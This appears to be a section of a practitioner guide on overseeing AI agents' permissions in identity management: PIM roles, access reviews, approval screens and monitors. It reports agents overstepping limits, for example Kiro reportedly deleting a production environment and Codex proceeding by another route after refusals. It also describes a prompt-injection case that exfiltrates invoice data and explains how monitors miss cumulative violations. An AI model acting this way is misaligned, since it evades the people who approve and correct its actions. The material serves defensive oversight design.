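### Which of these functions an agent can use

PIM was built around people, and much of it seems unavailable to agents. Administrators can assign roles to people, groups and the identities of programs, which Entra calls *service principals*. But the holder must take a step to activate a role, and a program may be unable to take it. In its instructions for Azure Lighthouse, a service for managing other organisations' Azure resources, Microsoft rules out eligible roles for service principals because they cannot elevate their own access.

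Each agent identity in Entra has either a service principal or a user account. The Lighthouse restriction probably applies to those with a service principal, but Microsoft's guidance on agent authorisation doesn't mention eligibility or activation. According to SailPoint's *User-Assigned Managed Identities*, the company's identity management software supports only active Azure roles for a related kind of program identity. This is consistent with the Lighthouse restriction, but it may reflect a limit of SailPoint's product.

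People can also become eligible for a role through a group. In Microsoft's tutorial, an administrator makes a specially protected group eligible for a role, and its members activate the role when they need it. Agent identities cannot join such groups.

| Function | Person | Agent identity |
|---|---|---|
| Hold an active role | Yes | Yes, if Microsoft permits the role for agents |
| Hold an active role between set dates | Yes | Probably; test it |
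| Become eligible through a role-assignable group | Yes | No |
| Activate an eligible role | Yes | Apparently not with a service principal; unclear with a user account |
| Give a reason and pass an MFA check | Yes | An agent can write a reason, but MFA is meant to establish that a person is present |

If an engineer activates their own role as a workaround and lets the agent work in their session, the problems of a borrowed account return. Microsoft moved its Access Review Agent away from this kind of arrangement by requiring customers who had run it under an administrator's identity to give it a separate one. Microsoft also advised against starting the agent from an account whose role came from a PIM activation.

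It would be better for a provisioning service to give the agent an active role with a start and end time after a person approves it. The service can handle both the request and the expiry through PIM's APIs. The agent must not hold the credential that creates the assignment, because it could then extend its own access.

For repairs that follow a fixed pattern, the agent may not need the Exchange role. It can propose the change and let the provisioning service make it, as with Emily's dashboard.

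### An activated role covers more than the task

Suppose the agent asks for the Exchange Administrator role for one hour "to stop the invoices mailbox forwarding to a former employee". The approver checks that the employee has left and approves the request. For the next hour, the agent can remove the forwarding, but it can also give itself access to the finance director's mailbox or create a rule that copies the whole company's email to an outside address.

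The stated reason doesn't prevent any of this. PIM records it so that administrators can see why somebody activated the role, and the email system doesn't compare it with the commands that follow. Emily's confirmation was much narrower because, as Vuppala writes in Biometric Update, it "covers one request, not a role."

Activation is still better for some work. If mail stops arriving at 3 a.m., nobody can list the necessary commands in advance, and requiring approval for each one would slow the repair without helping the approver understand it much better. But the approver should judge an activation by the worst thing the role would let its holder do, since approving the activation allows that too.

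Access gateways are a middle option. SC Media, drawing on interviews and a blog post from the identity company Saviynt, describes a gateway that checks each of an agent's calls against its purpose, the person it is working for and current risks. In one example, an agent needs one user's sales opportunities from Salesforce. It might download every user's opportunities and discard the rest, which gives the right answer but exposes data the user never asked for. An active role would permit that download, but the gateway could refuse it. This is a vendor's account of its own kind of product and includes no test results. The check also requires a description of the agent's purpose that is precise enough for software to compare with each call.

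### What a 99.2% fall in exposure means

An agent with a permanently active role can use it for all 720 hours of a 30-day month. If the company instead activates the role six times for one hour each, the exposure falls to six hours:

(720 − 6) ÷ 720 = 99.2%

This is a large improvement against an attacker who steals the agent's credential and can use it only briefly, at a moment unrelated to the agent's work. If the attacker can keep using the credential, the benefit shrinks. With activations evenly spaced, one every 120 hours, an intrusion that starts at a random time and lasts *d* hours overlaps an active hour with probability (*d* + 1) ÷ 120, up to a maximum of 1:

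| Length of the intrusion | Chance that the role becomes usable |
|---|---|
| A moment | 0.8% |
| 8 hours | 7.5% |
| 24 hours | 21% |
| 5 days | 100% |

With standing privilege, the chance would be 100% in every row. So just-in-time access helps most when the company also detects stolen credentials quickly or issues short-lived credentials. NIST notes that organisations commonly run short-lived agents, but not all realise that the agents' credentials should be equally short-lived.

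The 99.2% figure is also a poor measure of protection against the agent's own mistakes. The agent makes six repairs a month with either standing privilege or just-in-time access, and the role is active during all of them. If 1% of repairs went wrong, the company should expect 0.06 bad repairs a month in both cases. The same applies to instructions planted in a fault report, because the agent reads the report as part of the job for which it has the role. Just-in-time access would still prevent an overeager agent from changing settings when it was only supposed to read them.

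A short activation does not limit the damage an agent can do in any one hour. A human administrator who changed one mailbox every two minutes would make 4,800 changes in a 160-hour working month. An agent that makes one change a second can make 3,600 in one active hour and 21,600 in six, more than four times the administrator's monthly total. AWS warns that an agent can complete an unintended action before a person has time to intervene, so the approver may learn of the mistake only after the hour is over.

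An hourly cap of 50 changes, like the one suggested earlier for accounts, would limit one activation to 50 mailboxes and six activations to 300. But the rule that copies everybody's email to an outside address counts as one change, so the cap would not stop it. To prevent it, the company has to either give the agent a role that cannot create such rules or require separate approval for them.

Some effects also continue after the role expires. Expiry does not bring back data that the agent has sent out, and a new credential or forwarding rule keeps working until someone removes it. Microsoft also warns that an application may have stored a user's role and may continue to allow access after deactivation. A company can check for this by activating the role on a test account, waiting for it to expire and then trying to change a test mailbox.

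### The Kiro incident at AWS

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, stopped working in one of the two AWS Regions in mainland China. The Financial Times linked the disruption to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. It lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* repeats the newspaper's central claim that Kiro decided on its own to "delete and re-create the environment".

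Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. The newspaper's report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, covers two incidents in which engineers did not need a second person's approval before making changes, although they normally would have.

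Amazon rejected this account. It attributed the December disruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said the same fault could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change. It described the event as extremely limited and said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". In the newspaper's report, the company had denied only that the second incident affected a customer-facing AWS service.

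The two accounts disagree about the cause, but they are compatible on access. Amazon rejected the AI explanation and told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It responded by adding a human check, mandatory peer review for access to production (the systems that customers use).

Amazon is right that a role with excessive permissions is dangerous whoever uses it. But Kiro may still have made a difference, because an engineer with the same role might not have chosen to delete the environment. Outsiders can't tell whether it did without a record of what Kiro proposed and what the engineer saw.

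An AWS spokesperson told TechRadar that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts by default, and that users configure which actions it may take (*Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*). The public accounts don't establish whether the engineer had changed that setting or had accepted the deletion. The prompt goes to the person using the tool, who is also the requester, and an engineer who trusts the agent's plan has little reason to refuse authorisation.

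Peer review adds an independent check, but its value depends on what the reviewer has to approve. If a colleague approves an hour of production access to "fix Cost Explorer", the agent can still delete the environment during that hour. A reviewer who has to approve the deletion itself can ask why the repair requires it. Amazon refers to review of access in its statement but doesn't explain whether individual changes are also reviewed.

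### When an AI system recommends who keeps access

An *access review* is a periodic check of whether people and programs still need the permissions they hold. A scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate shows why these reviews are useful for agents. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and considers its permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits enough access to alter contracts and approve payments. A review would have given someone a chance to question whether the agent needed such broad access.

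When Microsoft promoted its Access Review Agent, an AI system for reviewing ordinary staff access, it acknowledged that reviewers face long lists with little context and tend to approve everything. The agent examined each person's access, recommended approval or denial and explained why. The reviewer could ask questions in a Teams chat before deciding.

Microsoft withdrew the agent before general release. It announced that it would remove the public preview on 27 March 2026 after customer feedback and apply what it had learned to its ordinary access reviews. It didn't say what the feedback was. Entradiff's *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) records that Microsoft also deleted the agent from its list of Entra agents a few days later. The design is still worth examining because developers of other products are likely to face the same choices.

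A fixed scoring method produced the recommendation. It considered past decisions, whether the person had signed in, whether their account was enabled, whether they had left the company or recently changed jobs, and how closely they were connected to others with the same access. A language model then turned these signals into a short justification and handled the conversation. This division was sensible because the model's explanation could not change the score, though a fluent explanation could make a weak recommendation sound convincing.

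Using past decisions in the score is more worrying. Suppose a manager approves a contractor's access in March without reviewing it. If the score counts that approval as a reason to keep the access, the June recommendation will rest partly on an unreviewed approval. The manager may then accept the recommendation because it looks like the result of a check. A better rule would ignore approvals that a reviewer gave in bulk or within a few seconds.

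The agent was also limited to 35 decisions per review, so it couldn't help with the long lists that Microsoft had complained about. It did not cover Entra roles, Azure roles or groups under PIM, which often give the most powerful access in a company. Its recommendations could differ from those in Microsoft's normal review portal, so two reviewers of the same group might receive opposite advice. Every reviewer also needed an additional Security Copilot role to use it, even though the review process is intended to reduce access.

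Microsoft's older recommendations do not need the agent. If somebody hasn't signed in for 30 days, Microsoft recommends denying access and shows the reviewer the date of the last sign-in. Another recommendation uses machine learning to estimate how close a person is to the rest of a group within the organisation. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Entra ID Access Reviews Get Machine Learning Recommendations* (2023) stresses that this depends on an accurate staff directory. If the directory still lists an employee under a manager they left two years ago, the estimate will be misleading, and the reviewer may not notice.

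An inactivity rule works better for people than for agents. The mail agent signs in every day to read settings, so it would never look inactive, even if it hadn't made a repair for six months. An agent that prepares quarterly accounts would look inactive for about two months in every three. Reviewers need to know when an agent last used each permission, as well as its current sponsor and purpose.

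### Whether reviewers decide or just agree

No public study seems to have measured how often access reviewers follow a wrong recommendation. Microsoft's claim that reviewers approve lists without proper checks is plausible, but Microsoft gave no figures and was advertising a remedy. The experiments in "How often reviewers catch a harmful action" give better evidence about human attention, though on other tasks.

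A company's own agreement rate can be misleading. Suppose the system makes 200 recommendations, of which 180 are right and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who accepts all of them agrees 100% of the time, and a perfect reviewer agrees 90% of the time. Someone who agrees 95% of the time has overruled ten recommendations, but those could be errors or correct answers. The company therefore needs some cases where it knows the right answer, such as access held by people who have already changed jobs. It could also ask reviewers to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation.

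The Access Review Agent submitted final decisions under the reviewer's identity, so the log correctly recorded who was responsible. But no one could tell from the log whether that person had read every case or just accepted every suggestion.

Some access reviews can finish without a human decision. ManageEngine's *How to manage permissions using access reviews in Microsoft Entra ID* lists four options for when a reviewer doesn't respond: leave access unchanged, remove it, approve it or follow the system's recommendation. A separate setting removes denied access automatically when the review ends. If a company combines that setting with the last option, the software can both make the decision and carry it out. This may be acceptable for low-risk access, such as a social club's mailing list. The company should still record the result as an automated decision, since an auditor might otherwise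 assume that the reviewer made it.

If nobody responds to the review of an agent's administrative role, the agent should lose that role, with a warning to the sponsor and the system's owner a week or two beforehand. The mail agent could keep its read-only role so that it continues to report faults while somebody follows up on the missing response. Removing all access at once risks the kind of overnight breakage described in the practitioner's playbook, and staff who have experienced that may approve by default at the next review.

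A new tool, a change of sponsor or a wider task should trigger an immediate review of an agent's access, in addition to scheduled reviews. With scheduled reviews alone, an agent whose work ends the day after a quarterly review may keep its access for another three months. The procurement agent in the Directorate's scenario could also have passed a review shortly before someone connected the vulnerable tool. Help Net Security goes further and recommends making permissions revocable in real time, with an investigation whenever an agent starts acting outside its intended scope.

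### Removing the agent

Temporary agents should expire by default, so that they keep running only if somebody decides to renew them. It is safer to disable an agent that has run for years before deleting it, because other systems may depend on it in ways nobody recorded. For example, the mail agent might supply a weekly report that the legal team uses. Leaving the agent disabled through a full month-end would expose most such dependencies while somebody could still switch it back on.

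The company then has to remove the agent's roles and revoke its keys and tokens, including any that the agent obtained by exchanging another token. The company should also look for things the agent created, such as credentials for other agents and forwarding rules, since deleting the agent doesn't necessarily delete these. If no other agent uses the blueprint, the administrator should remove the blueprint's permissions too. Otherwise, the next agent created from it will have access that the company thought it had retired.

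## What the reviewer needs to see

The controls described so far ensure that the right person decides and that the approved change is the one that runs, but not that the person understands the request. If a group's owner reads "add u-31877 to g-8841" and can't tell what it would do, they will probably click "approve" because the agent is usually right.

### Prompts that show commands instead of effects

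The best public record of this problem comes from coding agents. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing a computer's files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a way to attack and 83 pointed out a weakness without showing damage.

User review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically. In 31, the approval prompt was too uninformative for a sound decision. (Some reports had both problems.)

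In one example, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace a single word in a file. Codex asks the user to approve a line of shell script that checks that the file exists, makes the substitution and searches the result. The script changes only one word, but only somebody who reads shell script would know that. The prompt also includes an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite many other files. Shorter commands can be even harder to judge. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

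These counts don't give a failure rate, because people report what goes wrong and nobody counted the prompts that worked. Better prompts would solve only part of the problem, because mistakes by the model contributed to 168 reports and failures in the software running the agent contributed to 218.

People also read prompts selectively. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Among the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they skimmed them. Some looked mainly at one detail, such as the named file (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). These answers are self-reported, so people probably read less carefully than they suggest. A designer should assume that many approvers will read only one or two lines, and should put the most important fact in those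 lines.

### One access request, rewritten

Suppose Priya, a project manager, writes to her company's IAM agent on 3 March: "Please let Tom from the audit firm see the supplier price list until 14 March." The agent finds a group whose members can open the price list and sends the group's owner this request:

```
Allow add_member(group="g-8841", user="u-31877")?
Reason: needed to complete ticket 5512.
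```

The command is accurate and the reason is true, but the owner can't judge the request from either. A usable version has eight parts:

| Part | What the owner sees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | Priya, 3 March: "Please let Tom from the audit firm see the supplier price list until 14 March." | The ticket, word for word |
| Current state | Tom is a contractor and cannot open any finance folder. | Staff directory and access records |
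| Exact change | Add Tom to a group, with no end date. | The stored request |
| Target | The group Finance-Shared (g-8841), which opens 12 folders. | Access records |
| People affected | Tom, and 640 employees whose pay records he could read. | Folder catalogue |
| Consequence | Tom could read the price list and 11 other folders, including payroll. He could edit four of them. | Calculated from the group's permissions |
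| Reversibility | You can remove Tom at any time. This will not recall anything he has read or copied. | A fixed rule for this type of action |
| Evidence | Links to the ticket, Tom's contract and the folder list as of 10:42. Not checked: other applications that use this group. | The systems named above |

Priya asked for eleven days of access to one document, but the agent has proposed indefinite access to twelve folders. The owner can now easily see this mistake without knowing anything about the group beforehand.

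The screen should quote the original instruction because the agent's paraphrase may already contain its misunderstanding. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) showed 12 people three kinds of summary of an agent's finished work. People found the most errors with the summary built around the task's specification and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. This gives some support for leading with what the user asked for, but with only 12 participants it is suggestive at best.

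The list of people affected should include anyone whose data or access the change touches, as well as the person who benefits. In this example, the 640 employees are the main reason to refuse. Under reversibility, the screen should show the owner who can undo the change and what will remain afterwards. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether and how an action can be rolled back, with a stronger warning or an extra confirmation if recovery would be difficult.

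The sources in the last column matter because the agent's own account can be wrong. In another study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant used an agent to order food. The agent's log recorded three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. An access agent could be equally wrong about which folders a group gives access to.

Reviewers also learn little about an action's consequences from its technical name. For non-specialists, Yan sorted actions into four plain categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. An IAM team would need different categories, such as "gives someone new access", "lets someone grant access to others" and "could lock people out". Yan's prompts described each action without recommending approval. That is a good rule here too, because an owner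 who sees a button labelled "approve (recommended)" is told what to do before they have read anything.

Eight parts are still a lot for a busy reviewer to read. Each should fit on a line or two, with details behind links, and the consequence should appear directly above the buttons. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes reduced or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

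### When earlier steps make an action forbidden

Even a clear description of a single action can leave out the reason to refuse it. Hossain and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor.

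The user has permitted the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. A reviewer checking only this step has no reason to refuse it, yet sending the file does what the user prohibited. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) call this a *cumulative authorisation failure*. By contrast, a *local* violation, such as a transfer to a banned recipient, is visible in the request itself.

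The same thing can happen with access. An agent might create a group called "Audit support", add Tom, an outsider, and then ask for approval to share the payroll folder with the group. The group's name in that request looks like an internal team's, so the approver would have to know about the earlier steps to realise that Tom will be able to read the folder.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, around four principles:

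1. **Restate the user's intent.** Show the original restriction word for word.
2. **Bind the review to the exact action.** Show the real tool, file and recipient, and check again if any of them changes.
3. **Compose the consequence.** Describe in one statement what the pending action and the relevant earlier steps do together.
4. **Keep every claim checkable.** Link the statement to the recorded events behind it, and show missing evidence as missing.

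For the invoices, the screen shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the attachment would go to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation. The reviewer compares this information with "summary totals only", which appears at the top.

The statement comes from a monitor that records the agent's actual calls and their effects, and never reads the agent's description of them. The monitor also tracks *lineage*, meaning what each file came from. If an agent writes a new file *z′* after reading inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the new file inherits the ancestry of all of them:

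*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

This is deliberately cautious, because the agent may have read an input without copying anything from it. A legitimate summary also descends from the raw rows, so the monitor has to consider how the agent derived the file as well as its ancestry. It then returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its record is incomplete, "unknown".

### Four interfaces compared

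To test the screen, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person decided whether to approve 12 requests from an agent, six harmful and six legitimate, for a total of 960 decisions. The scenarios involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. The main measure was the *unsafe approval rate*, the share of harmful requests that reviewers approved, or one minus the catch rate.

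| Interface | What it showed | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate requests approved | Questions about the request answered correctly | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The description and the tool's actual arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | All of that, the user's original instruction and every event in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
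| Ledger | The same facts as the log, linked together and combined into a consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals were 30.8 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the conventional prompt. The difference in information between the conventional prompt and the log accounts for 22.5 of those points. The log and the ledger contain the same facts, so the remaining 8.3 points come from organisation alone.

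The evidence for better organisation is much weaker than the table suggests. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for task type, workflow length, decision order and repeated decisions by the same person, the estimated difference was −7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from −19.7 to 3.8. The ledger may prevent many more unsafe approvals than the log, or it may be slightly worse. An organisation has good grounds to show approvers the original instruction and the relevant history. The ledger's layout is promising, but an organisation should test it.

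Organisation had a clearer effect on speed. The extra information added about 22 seconds to the median decision, and the ledger reduced that by about five seconds. The interval for this reduction only just excluded zero, running from 0.1 to 11 seconds. Participants found the log and the ledger about equally demanding, and much more demanding than the conventional prompt.

The ledger did not help participants catch more of the violations that depended on several linked steps. They approved 7 of 30 requests containing these violations with each interface. A single statement may condense too much when data has passed through several files, and Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation for these cases.

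The added caution also led reviewers to refuse more legitimate requests. Suppose a company handles 1,000 requests, of which five are harmful (the 0.5% assumed earlier). At the rates in the study, replacing the conventional prompt with the ledger would lead reviewers to stop about 1.5 more harmful requests and wrongly refuse about 58 more legitimate ones. If each wrong refusal costs $50 to sort out, the ledger saves money when the average harmful action would cost more than about $1,900. This estimate excludes the cost of nearly five hours of extra reviewing. The ledger is clearly worthwhile for requests involving an administrator role, but probably not for those involving a mailing list.

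Those rates may not carry over to a real company. The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and half of the requests they saw were harmful. A professional who meets one harmful request in 200 may be less alert but also less inclined to refuse harmless ones. The researchers didn't register their analysis plan in advance, and they describe the results as exploratory.

### Whether the monitor finds the consequence

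The volunteers saw correct consequence statements, but a company's monitor would have to produce them. Hossain and colleagues therefore tested their monitor separately, without human reviewers. They ran two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on 24 attack scenarios and 24 harmless counterparts. The system approved every action automatically in half the runs, while in the rest a gate blocked any action the monitor rated as a violation or unknown.

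| | Llama, no gate | Llama, gate | Qwen, no gate | Qwen, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack runs with an unsafe effect | 52 of 120 | 6 of 120 | 58 of 120 | 7 of 120 |
| Harmless runs completed | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

This is a large improvement over approving everything, but it doesn't show that the monitor would do better than a person, because nobody reviewed the actions in either half.

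In another test, the monitor examined 120 points at which an agent was about to commit a violation. It flagged 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alarms at 120 harmless points. Without its memory of earlier steps, detection of cumulative violations fell from 86.2% to 20.0%.

The monitor also depends on complete records. When the researchers withheld some, it detected only 63.8% of cumulative violations. Agents also finished only 76.7% of harmless tasks, because the gate blocked unknown cases. A company whose applications log events inconsistently should expect results closer to these. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing, which seems better than blocking them all.

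A wrong or incomplete statement could mislead reviewers who would otherwise have looked at the log, and the study didn't test this. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study, which had 12 participants, gives some reason to worry. A redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than with the old display. A team introducing consequence statements should plant a few wrong ones in a trial and see whether reviewers open the evidence.

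### Approving a plan, a batch or a single action

An organisation also has to choose how much work each approval request covers. The agent could ask Priya to approve a plan before it starts: find a suitable group, add Tom, then tell Priya. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) describes a system like this, where the user can edit the steps first. The agent fills in the details of each action only when it reaches that step, so the plan Priya approves doesn't specify which group Tom will join. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level argument.

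A plan is still useful for catching a wrong goal or an unnecessary step. If the plan for sharing a price list begins with activating an administrator role, Priya can question it before the agent does anything. But a sensible plan can give false reassurance. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified their decision by pointing to the agent's reasonable process. Approving a plan should therefore not count as approving the sensitive actions within it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) likewise treats previewing a plan and confirming a step as separate checks, and reserves confirmation for steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope.

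A *batch* is a set of related changes that the agent prepares and the reviewer decides on together. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends showing the batch as a *diff*, a comparison of the state before and after. This can reveal a pattern that separate requests would hide, such as one contractor appearing in twenty group changes. But one bad row among thirty good ones is easy to miss. The screen should put unusual rows first, add up the access each person would gain and let the reviewer refuse individual rows.

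Batch review requires a way to hold the changes until somebody approves them. Zhong and colleagues built one for files, called YoloFS. The agent works as if its changes were real, but they don't reach the user's files until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of the 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, so they stayed in the batch for the user to reject. Whether a user would notice them depends on how clear the final comparison is. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it and interrupted the user less.

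Some actions can't wait for a batch review. YoloFS requests approval before sensitive reads because reading a password, for example, can't be undone. An IAM system could hold thirty group additions for review in the afternoon, but it would need a separate decision before the agent opened a payroll file or emailed a contractor.

How often an agent should stop for checks during a long task depends partly on how much time the checks take and save. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, compared checking only at the end with checking at intermediate points. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred the intermediate checks, which also cut the average completion time by 13.54% because people caught errors before the agent built on them. Their method chooses checkpoints to save time, which suits work that the agent can redo, but a team should place approvals for access changes according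 to the possible harm.

| What the reviewer approves | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss | A suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Wrong goal, unnecessary step | Wrong account, group or end date | Starting a long or unusual task |
| Batch | Patterns and outliers across related changes | One bad row in a long list | Adding thirty new employees to a group |
| Single action | Wrong target or excessive access | Harm that depends on earlier steps, unless the screen shows them | Granting an administrator role |

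### Approve, edit, refuse or reassign

Priya has a genuine reason for asking, so refusing Tom's request outright would delay legitimate work, but approving it would expose the payroll folder. The group owner who sees the request should therefore have four responses to choose from, rather than only "yes" and "no".

**Approve** means accepting exactly what the screen shows, so the labels on the controls must be accurate. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it once created an email draft without asking, apparently because an automatic check had inferred permission from the user's prompt. The draft was harmless, but anyone who chose that setting would reasonably have expected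 to be asked. The request must also come before any irreversible action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that asking afterwards only notifies the person and gives them no control.

**Edit** suits Tom's case best. The owner can replace membership of the group with read access to the price list, ending on 14 March. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar choice in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where a user can confirm an action, or the agent can return control so that a person can change the parameters or add context. Like any change to a pending request, an edit cancels the old request and creates a new one, which needs its own consequence statement. The owner should be able to narrow the access this way, but if they widen it, they become a requester and somebody else should approve the result.

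The screen could also make editing easier by offering alternatives, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests. Next to "add Tom to Finance-Shared", it might list "share only the price list until 14 March". Each option needs its own consequence statement, since the agent may have misunderstood the alternative too.

**Refuse** can mean refusing this method or refusing the result, and an agent may not be able to tell which. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from Codex. After a while it stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. The owner should therefore choose between the two meanings. Refusing the method would stop the agent from adding Tom to Finance-Shared but let it propose something narrower. Refusing the result would mean that Tom must not see the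 price list at all, so the workflow should reject any other request under the same ticket that would give him access to it.

The information shown after a refusal can also influence the next decision. *AC4A* (2026) describes an access system for agents. When the system denies an action, its dashboard lists the permissions that are still missing. This list is convenient for someone supervising their own agent, but in a company it could encourage an approver to keep granting permissions until the task succeeds. The system should therefore return the list to the requester as the basis for a new request.

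**Reassign** is for an owner who can't judge the request. The head of finance may own the group but not know whether the audit contract allows Tom to see pay records. Without this option, the owner has to guess or let the request expire. Like a backup approver, the new reviewer needs authority over the resource. The workflow should pass on the full request and the owner's question. It should also keep the original deadline visible, so that nobody approves in a hurry because a colleague held the request for most of the day.

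## How often reviewers catch a harmful action

The owner of Finance-Shared can narrow, refuse or reassign Tom's request only after noticing something wrong with it. The earlier calculations assumed that reviewers notice either 60% of harmful requests or 13.6%, a figure from an experiment with 1,053 software testers. Nobody seems to have measured how often trained IAM staff catch an agent's harmful requests, so the evidence has to come from similar tasks.

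### Approval fatigue and automation bias

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that follows many approval requests. After fifty harmless prompts, reading the next one carefully seems like wasted effort. Some people stop reading, and others switch the prompts off. Zhong and colleagues note that users of coding agents do this because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

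*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without seeking and weighing evidence. It can affect even a fully rested reviewer handling the first request of the day. A group owner who assumes that the agent has already checked Tom's contract will approve the request however short the queue is. Sending reviewers fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but it won't necessarily make them doubt the agent.

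In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a silent defect that the available checks didn't reveal. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they felt highly confident. Many checked the code but used generic checks that couldn't expose the defect, or saw evidence of it and misread it.

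Excessive access usually goes unnoticed. If the owner adds Tom to Finance-Shared, Tom can open the price list, Priya is satisfied and no error message appears, so nobody has a reason to check the access again.

### What an approval rate can show

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, although it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe. The approval rate alone can't settle the question. Suppose two reviewers each receive 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful:

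| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 100 of 100 | 14 of 100 |
| Harmless requests refused | 200 of 9,900 | 286 of 9,900 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Both reviewers refuse 300 requests, but one stops all the harm and the other stops almost none. People also refuse safe commands, for example because they want the agent to solve the problem another way.

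Changes in the rate are just as hard to interpret. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93% for the same product. Users may have become less careful since then, or the agent may now propose better commands.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they engage with plans more than with individual commands. But users may reject a plan because of its design, for example because it's too elaborate, so the figure doesn't show that they would find a harmful step in one.

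Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts are a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover programs such as Python, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. The 97% figure applies only to the prompts that users had not already switched off.

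### The parallel with repeated login prompts

Attackers already exploit approval fatigue in MFA. Many companies send a prompt to an employee's phone when someone enters that employee's password, and the employee taps to confirm. An attacker who has stolen the password can enter it repeatedly, perhaps in the middle of the night, until the employee taps "approve" to make the prompts stop. Even a small chance of success adds up. If the employee has a 2% chance of accepting each prompt, 30 prompts give the attacker a 45% chance of getting in:

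1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45

An agent that keeps resubmitting a refused request gains the same advantage, whether or not an attacker is steering it. The reviewer is also in a weaker position than the employee, who knows a login prompt is wrong if they aren't signing in. Reviewers expect requests from the agent all day, so another one doesn't warn them that something is wrong.

One defence for logins is *number matching*, which makes the employee type a number from the login screen into the phone. This works because an employee who didn't start the login can't see the number. Making an approver type the name of the group would stop them from tapping by reflex, but the name is on the same screen, so typing it shows only that they read one line. Locking out a requester after repeated refusals, as Kodathala and colleagues' gateway does, is more useful. Any later request should show the earlier refusals,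 so that the agent can't just wait for a different approver.

### The study of 1,053 testers

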